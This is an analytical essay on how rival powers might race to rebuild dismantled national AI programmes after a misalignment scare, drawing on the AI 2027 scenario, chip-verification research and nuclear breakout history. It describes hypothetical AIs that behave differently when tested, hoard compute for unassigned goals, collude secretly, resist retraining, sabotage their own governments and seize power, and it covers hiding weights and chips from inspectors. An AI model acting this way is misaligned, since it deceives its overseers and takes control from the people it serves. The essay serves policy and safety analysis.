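# Races to Rebuild National AI Programmes After They Have Been Dismantled

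## What a race to rebuild AI would be

In a reconstitution race, states that gave up a capability under an agreement rebuild it because each fears that the other will rebuild first. Nuclear strategists have discussed such races since the Cold War debates over disarmament. The same problem could arise with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) if two rival powers dismantled their national AI programmes, came to depend on one AI system that they had designed together, and then found reason to distrust it. Little has been published on that exact case. The closest work concerns nuclear weapons and proposals to pause AI development, so much of what can be said about it is inference from those fields.

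Suppose two rival powers sign a settlement. Each deletes its most capable AI models, hands most of its AI chips to inspectors and moves its researchers to other work. Both now use a shared successor AI, which they designed jointly to replace the two national ones. It manages supply chains, advises ministries and helps to police the settlement. It works well for four years. Then a joint audit team reports that the system behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, and that it has been reserving computing power for a purpose nobody gave it. The auditors disagree about whether this is a fault or the system has aims of its own. Both governments get the report on the same afternoon. In both capitals, someone asks how long it would take to get a national AI running again, and then how long it would take the other side.

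A race could start even if neither government wants one. Each might prefer that both stay disarmed and repair the shared system together. But a government that holds back while its rival rebuilds could end up facing an advanced AI with none of its own, and it cannot be sure what the rival kept.

### Basic terms

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese intelligence steals a leading American model as a file of about 2.5 terabytes. The thieves take it in 25 pieces from 25 servers, and the active part of the operation lasts less than two hours.

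Compute means the chips (such as Nvidia processors), data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses the word more narrowly, to mean the chips, and calls access to them the most important ingredient in developing AI. Compute is bulky, draws power and can't be copied like a file.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. For example, a system built to serve two nations would be misaligned if it served them only for as long as this brought it more computing power, and it might still behave perfectly well for years. An appendix to *AI 2027* explains why this is hard to rule out. Developers can write down the goals and principles they want and train a model on them, but they cannot check whether the model has adopted them or has only learned to look as if it had. A misalignment scare therefore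 arises from evidence, true or false, that the shared successor AI has unintended goals, such as the audit report in the scenario above.

Reconstitution means rebuilding a capability that a state dismantled under an agreement. A state could do this by training a new national model after deleting the old one, or by loading a hidden copy of the old weights onto chips. Latency is having the means to build something without having built it. A country with uranium-enrichment plants and trained physicists but no bomb has nuclear latency. The AI equivalent would be a country with chips in a warehouse and former AI researchers working in its banks. Breakout time is the time between the decision to rebuild and having a usable capability. If a government gives the order in March and has a working model in September, its breakout time was six months.

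Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by moving first in a crisis. If each power in the scenario needed a year to rebuild, inspectors noticed within a month, and the other side responded at once, the first mover would wreck the settlement for a lead of a month at most. If rebuilding took only two weeks and the inspectors were no faster, the first mover could have a working AI before its rival knew that anything had happened, and waiting would be dangerous. These figures are invented, but they show why breakout time means little unless it is compared with the response window, the time a state has to detect and answer a rival's rebuild before the rival's lead becomes decisive.

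### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

The idea of a jointly designed successor comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. According to the group's *About Us* page, the scenario drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. The group presents it as a forecast rather than a recommendation, and makes its policy proposals in a separate work, Plan A. The story has two endings, and a treaty AI called Consensus-1 appears in both.

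In the darker ending, the United States and China spend 2028 filling their arsenals with weapons designed by their AIs. The American system, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart then propose that both countries replace them with a successor whose goal is for America and China alike to flourish. The two AIs design the successor and its hardware together, and each country replaces the chips that run its old AI under international monitoring. The Agreement is a deception. Both old AIs were misaligned, and the successor inherits the distorted values of both and has no rival left. It waits longer than a human plotter would, while public trust grows week by week, and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

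The other ending describes the mechanism in more detail. The American AI, Safer-4, is aligned, while China's DeepCent-2 is not and secretly admits this to Safer-4. In July 2028 the two make a private deal over the resources of outer space and hide it behind a public peace treaty. Since neither trusts the other, they design a new AI to enforce the terms. Its first duty is to uphold the treaty, ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run nothing else. Over several months, chip factories switch to making these chips and each side refits its data centres in small steps, timed so that both finish at about the same time and neither can gain by backing out halfway. The two sides don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips on both sides run the treaty AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a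 civil war at home.

Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains a race to rebuild. In the first, people learn the truth too late to act on it. In the second, Chinese leaders learn around 2030 that their AI has betrayed them, when it sabotages their efforts to put down protests, and they lose power. A race to rebuild would happen in a branch that *AI 2027* does not follow, in which governments find the flaw while they are still strong enough to act.

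On that branch, some of the features that make Consensus-1 acceptable to two enemies would make a scare worse. This is an inference from the scenario's design and does not appear in the scenario itself. Because Consensus-1 resists retraining, neither side can quietly turn it against the other, but neither can easily repair it either. The leftover chips matter little while everyone expects the treaty AI to keep the peace, but if it came under suspicion, whoever held them would have a head start in rebuilding. The Chinese leadership's fate adds a further complication, because a shared AI might be loyal to one signatory and betray the other, in which case only one of them would have reason to be frightened.

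A system as powerful as Consensus-1 could prevent a rebuild, and then there would be no race. A race requires a weaker shared AI that both powers depend on but can still switch off or work around. No one knows how long any real system would stay in that condition.

### What "dismantled" could mean

A government could describe its AI programme as dismantled after deleting its models, surrendering its chips or dispersing its staff, even if it had done only one of these.

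Deletion is the easiest of these steps to carry out and the hardest to verify. Inspectors can watch technicians erase a file, but they cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. The kind of inspection described in the scenario *AI 2027* would not settle the matter, because it confirms what the chips are running, and a stored copy is not running on any chip. The same scenario illustrates how useful an old copy could be. When the fictional American laboratory OpenBrain catches its best model, Agent-4, deceiving it, the laboratory shuts Agent-4 down, restarts an older model and within weeks has trained a more transparent replacement from a still older one, Agent-2. OpenBrain had enormous compute and some help from Agent-4 itself, so its speed is no guide to how fast a stripped-down programme could recover, but the example suggests why a government might be tempted to keep an archive.

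Chips are easier to count, but "surrendered" could mean that a state destroys them, places them in joint custody, or exchanges them for locked ones, as in *AI 2027*. To rebuild, a state that destroyed its chips would have to make or buy new ones, whereas a state whose chips sit in joint custody on its own soil could send soldiers to take them back. In either case, the buildings, power lines and chip factories may remain.

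Researchers keep their knowledge of algorithms when they change jobs, and published papers preserve it whatever happens to the machines. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. The date of the settlement would greatly affect how much useful knowledge people still had. By the end of 2027 in the scenario, AIs do all of the AI research in both countries, and the remaining human specialists soon cannot keep up with them. If two powers dismantled their programmes at that point, each would lose the AIs that had been doing its research, and a rebuild would have to start from whatever people still understood.

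### How it would differ from the first race

In the original race, nobody knows for certain whether a given level of capability is attainable or which methods will reach it. States that rebuild have reached it before, so they know it is attainable and remember at least some of what failed. That should shorten the work for both sides. It also removes one reason for calm, because neither government can assume that its rival will probably fail.

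They would also start from a low level, so a small difference in compute could matter a great deal. In *AI 2027*'s account of the first race, the United States at one stage has five times as much compute as China, which fears falling permanently behind. Ten thousand chips would be trivial in a race on that scale, where a programme might have ten million. After dismantling, the same number hidden away would be a commanding advantage over a country that had honestly given up all of its own. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, similarly warned that in a world without nuclear weapons, a small head start in rearming could count for a lot.

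A danger to both sides sets off the second race. If the shared AI really is misaligned, both governments have the same interest in containing it, which was never true of the earlier rivalry. But each also has a legitimate reason to rebuild alone, because it may want its own AI to test the shared one or resist it. From outside, a rebuild for that purpose looks the same as a bid for supremacy, and a government could not prove otherwise by declaring good intentions, since a cheat would declare them too. *AI 2027* describes a smaller version of this problem. American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse.

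A rebuild could also repeat the original mistake. In the same scenario, China's leaders suspect that their model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so they adopt an alignment method that merely seems likely to work. Two governments rebuilding in a hurry would be under similar pressure, and could end up with three AIs that nobody trusts instead of one.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

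No agreement to retire national AI systems exists, and the United States and China have so far mostly agreed to talk. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the two governments would discuss AI. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced more definite plans. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November. Both governments also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

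The channel is the closest thing now in prospect to what the two governments in the opening scenario would need on the afternoon of the audit, but its scope is vague. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what notifications each side would give the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether signs of misalignment would qualify before they had caused any damage.

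Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China's official summary had one line on AI, calling for it to be "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about weapons, describing an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (Reuters, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

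None of this comes close to giving up a national programme, and American policy is moving in the opposite direction. White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Euronews (2026), in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, reported that the two presidents were similarly far apart on the day they met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that in the same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

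## What survives when a national AI programme is dismantled

A dismantled AI programme can leave behind hidden copies of its models' weights, uncounted chips and people who remember how it worked. All of these lose value over time, so the longer the settlement had lasted before the scare, the less a government would have to rebuild with.

### Weights

A model with two trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) takes up two terabytes at one byte per parameter, and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top openly published models at about one terabyte. The paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain the technology.

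Barnett points out that ordinary training makes it even harder to prove that no copy of a deleted model survives, because developers spread many copies of the weights across chips and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help but would not be conclusive, because the developer has better access to its own hardware than any outsider and may be the one making the extra copy. Surveillance may also start too late if it begins only once the model exists.

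Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Even an honest government that had erased everything could not prove it. He concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models and not count on removing them afterwards. It is too late for that in a reconstitution race, because both powers trained their models before they signed.

A hidden copy of a model is unusable without enough chips to run it. The computer has to hold the model's weights in its chips' fast memory, then do roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every word or fragment of a word it produces. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them, and more in practice, because the text in progress takes up memory too. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each word, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required.

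Running one copy of a two-terabyte model takes about 25 chips, which is not many. By Barnett's account, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few can run the finished model. Weights can therefore still be of some use without a large stock of chips. A government with a few dozen chips could ask its old model questions, have it write code, or use it to help examine the suspect shared AI. It could not run a country's supply chains or replace a large laboratory with so few. With 10,000 chips it could run up to 400 copies of the model, each handling many tasks at once, which begins to resemble a research programme.

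A weights file preserves the results of the compute used to train it, so a state that has kept one can skip the training run, the stage that needs the most chips at once. Hidden weights and hidden chips are therefore more useful together than separately. Inspectors who removed 99% of a country's chips might make a new frontier training run impossible but still leave plenty for running an old model.

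The model file can last indefinitely if someone copies it to a new drive every few years, but it becomes less useful. The model contains no information about events after its training, and the software used to run it may not work with the available chips. Progress in algorithms matters more, because it makes a replacement easier to train. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 1,200 four years later for a run of the same length, so a hidden copy would save its owner much less compute. The high end gives less than one chip, which is mainly a reason not to project the fastest rates four years ahead.

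Those rates also come from a period of open competition, when researchers published freely and had ever more chips to experiment on. A settlement that restricted research would slow progress. The better the restrictions worked, the longer an old model would stay close to the best that any national programme could produce, so a party that had hidden weights would gain most if everyone else complied.

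### Chips

Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed by watching it being shredded, but finding all the chips is harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the few places that make them, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would first use declarations, site visits and production records to establish where the chips are, then make sure that none leave those locations.

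The most specific estimates of how well governments could find AI chips come from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and first have to locate each other's chips. Plan A moves the chips to monitored data centres rather than destroying them, but a dismantling agreement would have to begin with the same count. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the project, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Inspectors would find the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips.

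The group also estimated how much compute a state could hold back if it prepared in advance. According to a reader's comment quoting the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 0.5%, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. The estimate assumes that the American side carries out the plan's policies competently. The group thinks a covert American project could probably divert a similar share, though it has studied that case less closely.

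These are judgements by a small team. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty".

Public data give a rough check on the 98.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers using public sources had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could also trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and a separate public catalogue of data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips, though its compilers looked only for the largest facilities. Inspectors would have to do much better than outside researchers have to reach 98.5%. They might do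 so with access to sales records and help from intelligence agencies, but nobody has yet tried.

The research group Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The Chinese government may know exactly where these chips are, but an inspector relying on official sales records would look in the wrong place for perhaps twice the share of chips that Plan A expects to go missing altogether.

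The estimates are also ambiguous. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 9% of the world's AI compute. *Introducing Plan A* applies its 98.5% figure for located chips to China's own chips as well as to the world total. The remaining 1.5% of China's chips would be only about 0.14% of world compute, near the bottom of the group's range for a covert project. The median diversion of 0.5% of world compute would be about one in 18 of China's chips. China's share could be quite different by the time of a settlement, but the two estimates are not equivalent.

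The number of hidden chips also depends on the total stock. Half a per cent of today's roughly 20 million chips is about 100,000. The group's median of 1.5 million implies a world stock of around 300 million at the start of the deal. If the powers signed after several more years of building, the same percentage would therefore amount to far more hidden computing power.

### How long hidden chips last

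Estimates of a chip's working life vary widely. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a pessimistic estimate of one to three years. That range rests partly on the opinion of one unnamed Google architect, who thought heat and electrical stress would wear out a heavily used chip within three years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses data from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 18,688 graphics chips ran for an average of about 2.8 years before failing.

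More recent evidence suggests that AI chips last longer. An AFP report published by SpaceDaily in December 2025 cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9% among the chips behind its Llama model. In the same report, Nvidia defends the industry's usual assumption that chips last four to six years. The blogger Sean Goedecke also cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old chips in full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server built on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. These companies have an interest in their hardware appearing durable, but customers can still rent A100s.

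The difference between Meta's and Titan's chip failure rates would matter after a few years of disarmament. At Meta's rate, about 69% of chips would still work after four years of constant use, compared with about 30% at Titan's. Both figures probably understate how many chips would survive in storage, where they avoid the heat and electrical load that wear out chips in use. A state that stored its chips carefully might still be able to use most of them after a decade, but it would also need functioning memory, cooling and network equipment, and people who remembered how to connect it all.

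Owners usually replace chips because better ones arrive. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use for training frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when published. For the five designs it studied from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median time from release to last use was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. In ordinary competition, a stockpile would therefore be out of date in about four years.

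The value of an old chip stockpile after a settlement would depend on what other hardware was available. If both powers had destroyed everything newer, the stockpile would be the best hardware either of them had. If new chips were running the shared AI in data centres on each side's territory, a government that could seize its share of them would have little need for the stockpile. *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts Nvidia's GB200 at four to five times the speed of an H100 for running models, so 100,000 stockpiled H100s would match only 20,000 to 25,000 of the newer chips.

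### Chip factories

A state with no hidden chips and none to seize would have to make new ones, which would take far longer. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain controlled by a handful of firms. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. A secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today because the necessary plant is too large and complex. Barnett adds that new ways of manufacturing semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

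Neither superpower has the whole chip supply chain at home. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists some 400 open research questions, including how long it would take a country to produce AI chips domestically from various starting levels of capability. A settlement that closed the chip factories as well as removing the chips would take away the means of rebuilding that are hardest to replace. The powers would probably not go that far, because the same industry supplies phones, cars and hospitals, and somebody has to make the chips for the shared AI. A factory that had only switched to treaty chips, as in *AI 2027*, could switch back much faster than anyone could build a new one.

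### Know-how

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh made an influential case that a state can lose the ability to build a weapon. They start by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, in their definition as Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes it, is information that people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions.

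If weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, it depends on the particular people who have that knowledge. If they stop work and die without training successors, their knowledge is lost, even if every textbook survives. A state that wanted nuclear weapons again would then have to repeat something like the original invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention, though they qualify the claim.

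Much of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the weapon would be easy once someone had produced the material for it. The first plans provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, most of them working on practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

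Copying the bomb was also hard. The main example in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of Mackenzie and Spinardi's research, is the Soviet Union. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

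Designing nuclear weapons still required judgement after half a century of computing. The American designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed used programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, and they considered a prediction within 25% of the measured yield pretty good. One said the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time, and the number was falling.

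The paper acknowledges two limits to this argument. Part of the Soviet delay came from the labour of producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, not from a lack of tacit knowledge, and people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. A third limit is that the Soviet and British cases concern states building a bomb for the first time, whereas a reconstitution race would involve states rebuilding something they had built before. Knowledge that disappears only when its holders die takes decades to disappear. Four years into a settlement, most of the former researchers would be out of practice but alive and easy to call back.

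A programme needs more than surviving individual skill to restart. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons programme as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, which breaks down if nobody keeps paying for it, recruiting for it and defending it politically. In this account, disarmament is more or less irreversible depending on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. No procedure can guarantee irreversibility, and a determined state with enough time and money could probably always rebuild. A country with a civil nuclear industry or nuclear-powered submarines would find it easier than one without. By analogy, a country that kept its software companies, ordinary data centres and university courses in machine learning would keep much of the base for an AI programme, and it is hard to imagine either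 power giving those up.

### Tacit knowledge in AI

AI development involves tacit knowledge. Large training runs fail in ways that published papers do not describe, so engineers who have rescued a failing run are valuable. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. This could mean that the skill is hard to pass on, but it may also reflect how few people get to work with enough chips.

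Much more of the relevant knowledge is explicit in AI than in weapons design. Even leading companies still publish some of their methods, and anyone can download and study the open models. A weapons designer's code only approximates an explosion, so someone has to judge how far to trust it, whereas running the code that trains an AI model produces the model itself. A team that had kept the code, the data and the settings, and could get similar chips, could therefore rerun the training and get a similar model without fully understanding why it worked.

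Automation further weakens the uninvention argument. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and Barnett describes the companies as racing to automate AI research and development. When a model can design an experiment, find the fault in a failed training run and explain the fix to a newcomer, its weights contain some of the skill that only people used to have. MacKenzie and Spinardi's case depends on tacit knowledge being impossible to copy and certain to die with its holders, but a model file can be copied and can outlast the researchers. A state that has hidden a two-terabyte model has therefore also kept some of the know-how needed for research.

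A surviving model would be of limited help in rebuilding. Models learn from what people recorded, so it may lack the unrecorded habits of the laboratory that built it, and nobody can use it without the chips to run it. After a misalignment scare, a government that had just learned not to trust one advanced AI would also be relying on an older one, built by similar methods, to help make the replacement.

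Automation would also widen the gap between an honest state and a cheat. In a programme run mostly by people, a government that deleted its models would still have its researchers, while a rival that secretly kept a copy would have similar researchers plus an old model. If AI had been doing most of the research, the honest government would lose most of its research capacity along with the weights, and the cheat would lose much less. This inference from the nuclear argument suggests that states would fear hidden copies more as laboratories automated more of their research.

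To check that know-how has gone, or at least is not being used, inspectors have to keep track of people. Barnett suggests regularly interviewing researchers about their work, and thinks there are so few top specialists that a government would find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret project unnoticed. The method would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, and inspectors would learn much less from it once AI systems could do the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including measures aimed at covert projects, high-risk organisations and declared chips. Such measures could show that people had stopped working on AI.

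### Iraq and South Africa

Two nuclear cases show that the same kinds of remnant can differ greatly in importance. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear programme under international inspection. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, buried some design documents and sample components at his home in Baghdad, where they stayed until he handed them to American officials in 2003. The government also kept many of its trained nuclear scientists in state jobs.

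Iraq preserved the remains of its nuclear programme, but they came to very little. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991, made no concerted effort to restart it, and steadily lost the ability to do so. The tacit-knowledge argument helps to explain why. Mackenzie and Spinardi describe how, before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had been unusually successful at buying equipment but needed time to learn how to use it, and had not solved all the problems of producing bomb material or designing a weapon.

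South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them around the end of the Cold War, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compared old production records with the enriched uranium still in the country and visited the sites they asked to see. They found nothing to suggest that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. Ritchie regards the case as close to the disarmament of an established nuclear power, which has not yet happened. The engineers kept their expertise, and the uranium stayed in the country under international safeguards, but neither caused much alarm. The government had given up its weapons voluntarily, opened its records and had no nuclear-armed neighbour waiting to see whether it would rebuild.

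The South African inspection worked because uranium can be accounted for. Inspectors could use the amount of ore and electricity a plant took in to calculate the most bomb material it could have produced, then compare that with what they found. A similar calculation is possible for chips, since no one can hide more than the factories have made. It isn't possible for model weights, because copying them uses up nothing that an inspector could measure.

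Iraq is the more worrying precedent for a reconstitution race. The items it had hidden were nearly worthless, but its record of hiding things made its denials hard to believe. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, citing weapons programmes that had ended years earlier. Hidden model weights discovered in the fourth year of an AI settlement would be much harder to dismiss than a few buried centrifuge parts, because their owner would already have a complete model and need only the chips to run it, whereas Iraq would have needed thousands of working centrifuges to make a bomb.

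## Nuclear breakout time: how it is estimated and how it has affected crises

Iran has had thousands of working centrifuges, which Iraq lacked, and for two decades other governments have tried to estimate how quickly it could use them to make a bomb. They usually quote Iran's breakout time, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, defines as the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. This is narrower than the time from a decision to a usable capability.

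### How the estimate works

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use fuel with less than 5%, and bombs need about 90%. A centrifuge raises the share slightly by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts outwards. A plant links many centrifuges into chains called cascades. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and the breakout estimate is a division:

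breakout time = work still needed for one bomb ÷ work the installed centrifuges can do per year

The work still needed depends on how much material the state wants, how enriched its starting stock already is, and how much uranium-235 it is willing to leave in the waste. The standard formula is:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses, in kilograms, of the product, the waste and the starting material, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each.

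A common working assumption is that one bomb requires 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235. A state that started from natural uranium would need about 5.5 tonnes of it and 4,800 separative work units, if the waste contained 0.3% uranium-235. A state that started from 40 kg already enriched to 60% would need only 67 units, if the waste contained 10%. The difference is large because enrichment is mostly the removal of uranium-238. Going from natural uranium to 60% removes more than 99% of the original mass, while going from 60% to 90% removes only 15 of the remaining 40 kg.

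In 2023, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, calculated that Iran could make one bomb's worth of material in 12 days from 40 kg of 60% uranium, using three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges (Algemeiner, *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, 2023). By the formula above, those cascades would do about 2,000 units of work a year. Starting from natural uranium, they would need more than two years. The stockpile can therefore matter far more than the number of centrifuges, and this became important once bombs had destroyed most of Iran's centrifuges.

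### What the estimate leaves out

A state with enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb still has to turn it into metal, machine the metal into a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly. When negotiators finished the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American intelligence agencies thought this work would take Iran about a year. They assumed that Iran could do it while still enriching uranium, so the time to a finished bomb would be whichever of the two took longer. In 2022, a State Department official still estimated that building the weapon would take about a year. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress in 2023 that it would take several months, but did not explain his assumptions.

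Breakout time could therefore fall sharply without bringing a finished bomb any closer. Governments still watched it, partly because enrichment is easier to monitor than the later work of building a weapon. Inspectors visit declared enrichment plants and measure what goes in and out. Weapon-building could take place in an ordinary building. American intelligence officials said in 2024 that they would detect it, but their ability to do so has not been tested in Iran.

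The best-known estimates also assume that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the US government nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment in Iran. Negotiators could at least count declared centrifuges, and a State Department official defended breakout time as "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals.

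The calculation does not cover the political decision to build a bomb. In 2025 American intelligence agencies publicly assessed that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Japan has had the plants and expertise to make a bomb for decades, and its breakout time rarely worries anyone.

### Iran from the nuclear deal to 2025

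American estimates for Iran have covered both the time needed to produce the material for a bomb and the time needed to finish one. Before the 2015 deal, the Obama administration put the time to produce the material at two to three months. The Congressional Research Service gives later estimates for the material and early estimates for a finished bomb. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald, gives more recent estimates for a finished bomb, based on anonymous sources.

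| Period | Material for one bomb | Finished bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the 2015 deal | Two to three months | About a year |
| Under the deal | At least a year | About a year |
| 2022 | As little as one week | About a year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than one week | Three to six months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | Unclear | Nine months to a year |
| May 2026 | Unclear | Nine months to a year |

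The negotiators designed the deal to keep the first of these figures at a year or more for at least ten years. They limited both the work Iran would need to do for a bomb and the rate at which it could do it. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to 3.67%. That amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a third of the amount in 25 kg of bomb material. Iran could also run only 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, each capable of roughly 0.8 units of work a year. If it used its permitted stock and added natural uranium, Iran would have needed some 3,900 units of work for one bomb, and its centrifuges could do about 4,000 a year.

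President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in July 2019. It installed more and better centrifuges and, from 2021, built up a stock of highly enriched uranium. By November 2024 the stock was large enough, if enriched further, for more than a dozen weapons. The time needed to make material for the first of them had fallen from a year to about a week.

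State Department officials said that even if Iran had gone back to the deal's original limits, its breakout time would not have returned to a full year, because its engineers had learned to operate more advanced centrifuges. The engineers would have kept that experience even if Iran had dismantled the machines.

The importance of Iran's short breakout time depended on what inspectors could see. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* says the breakout time was close to zero before June 2025, but that inspectors visited the enrichment plants regularly and would have detected a rush to produce weapons-grade material. The Institute for Science and International Security was less confident in 2023, warning that Iran could delay the inspectors' access. With a breakout time of 12 days, a two-week delay would have given Iran enough time to break out before inspectors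 returned.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the bombing. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the war started, and inspectors had been due to visit it on 13 June.

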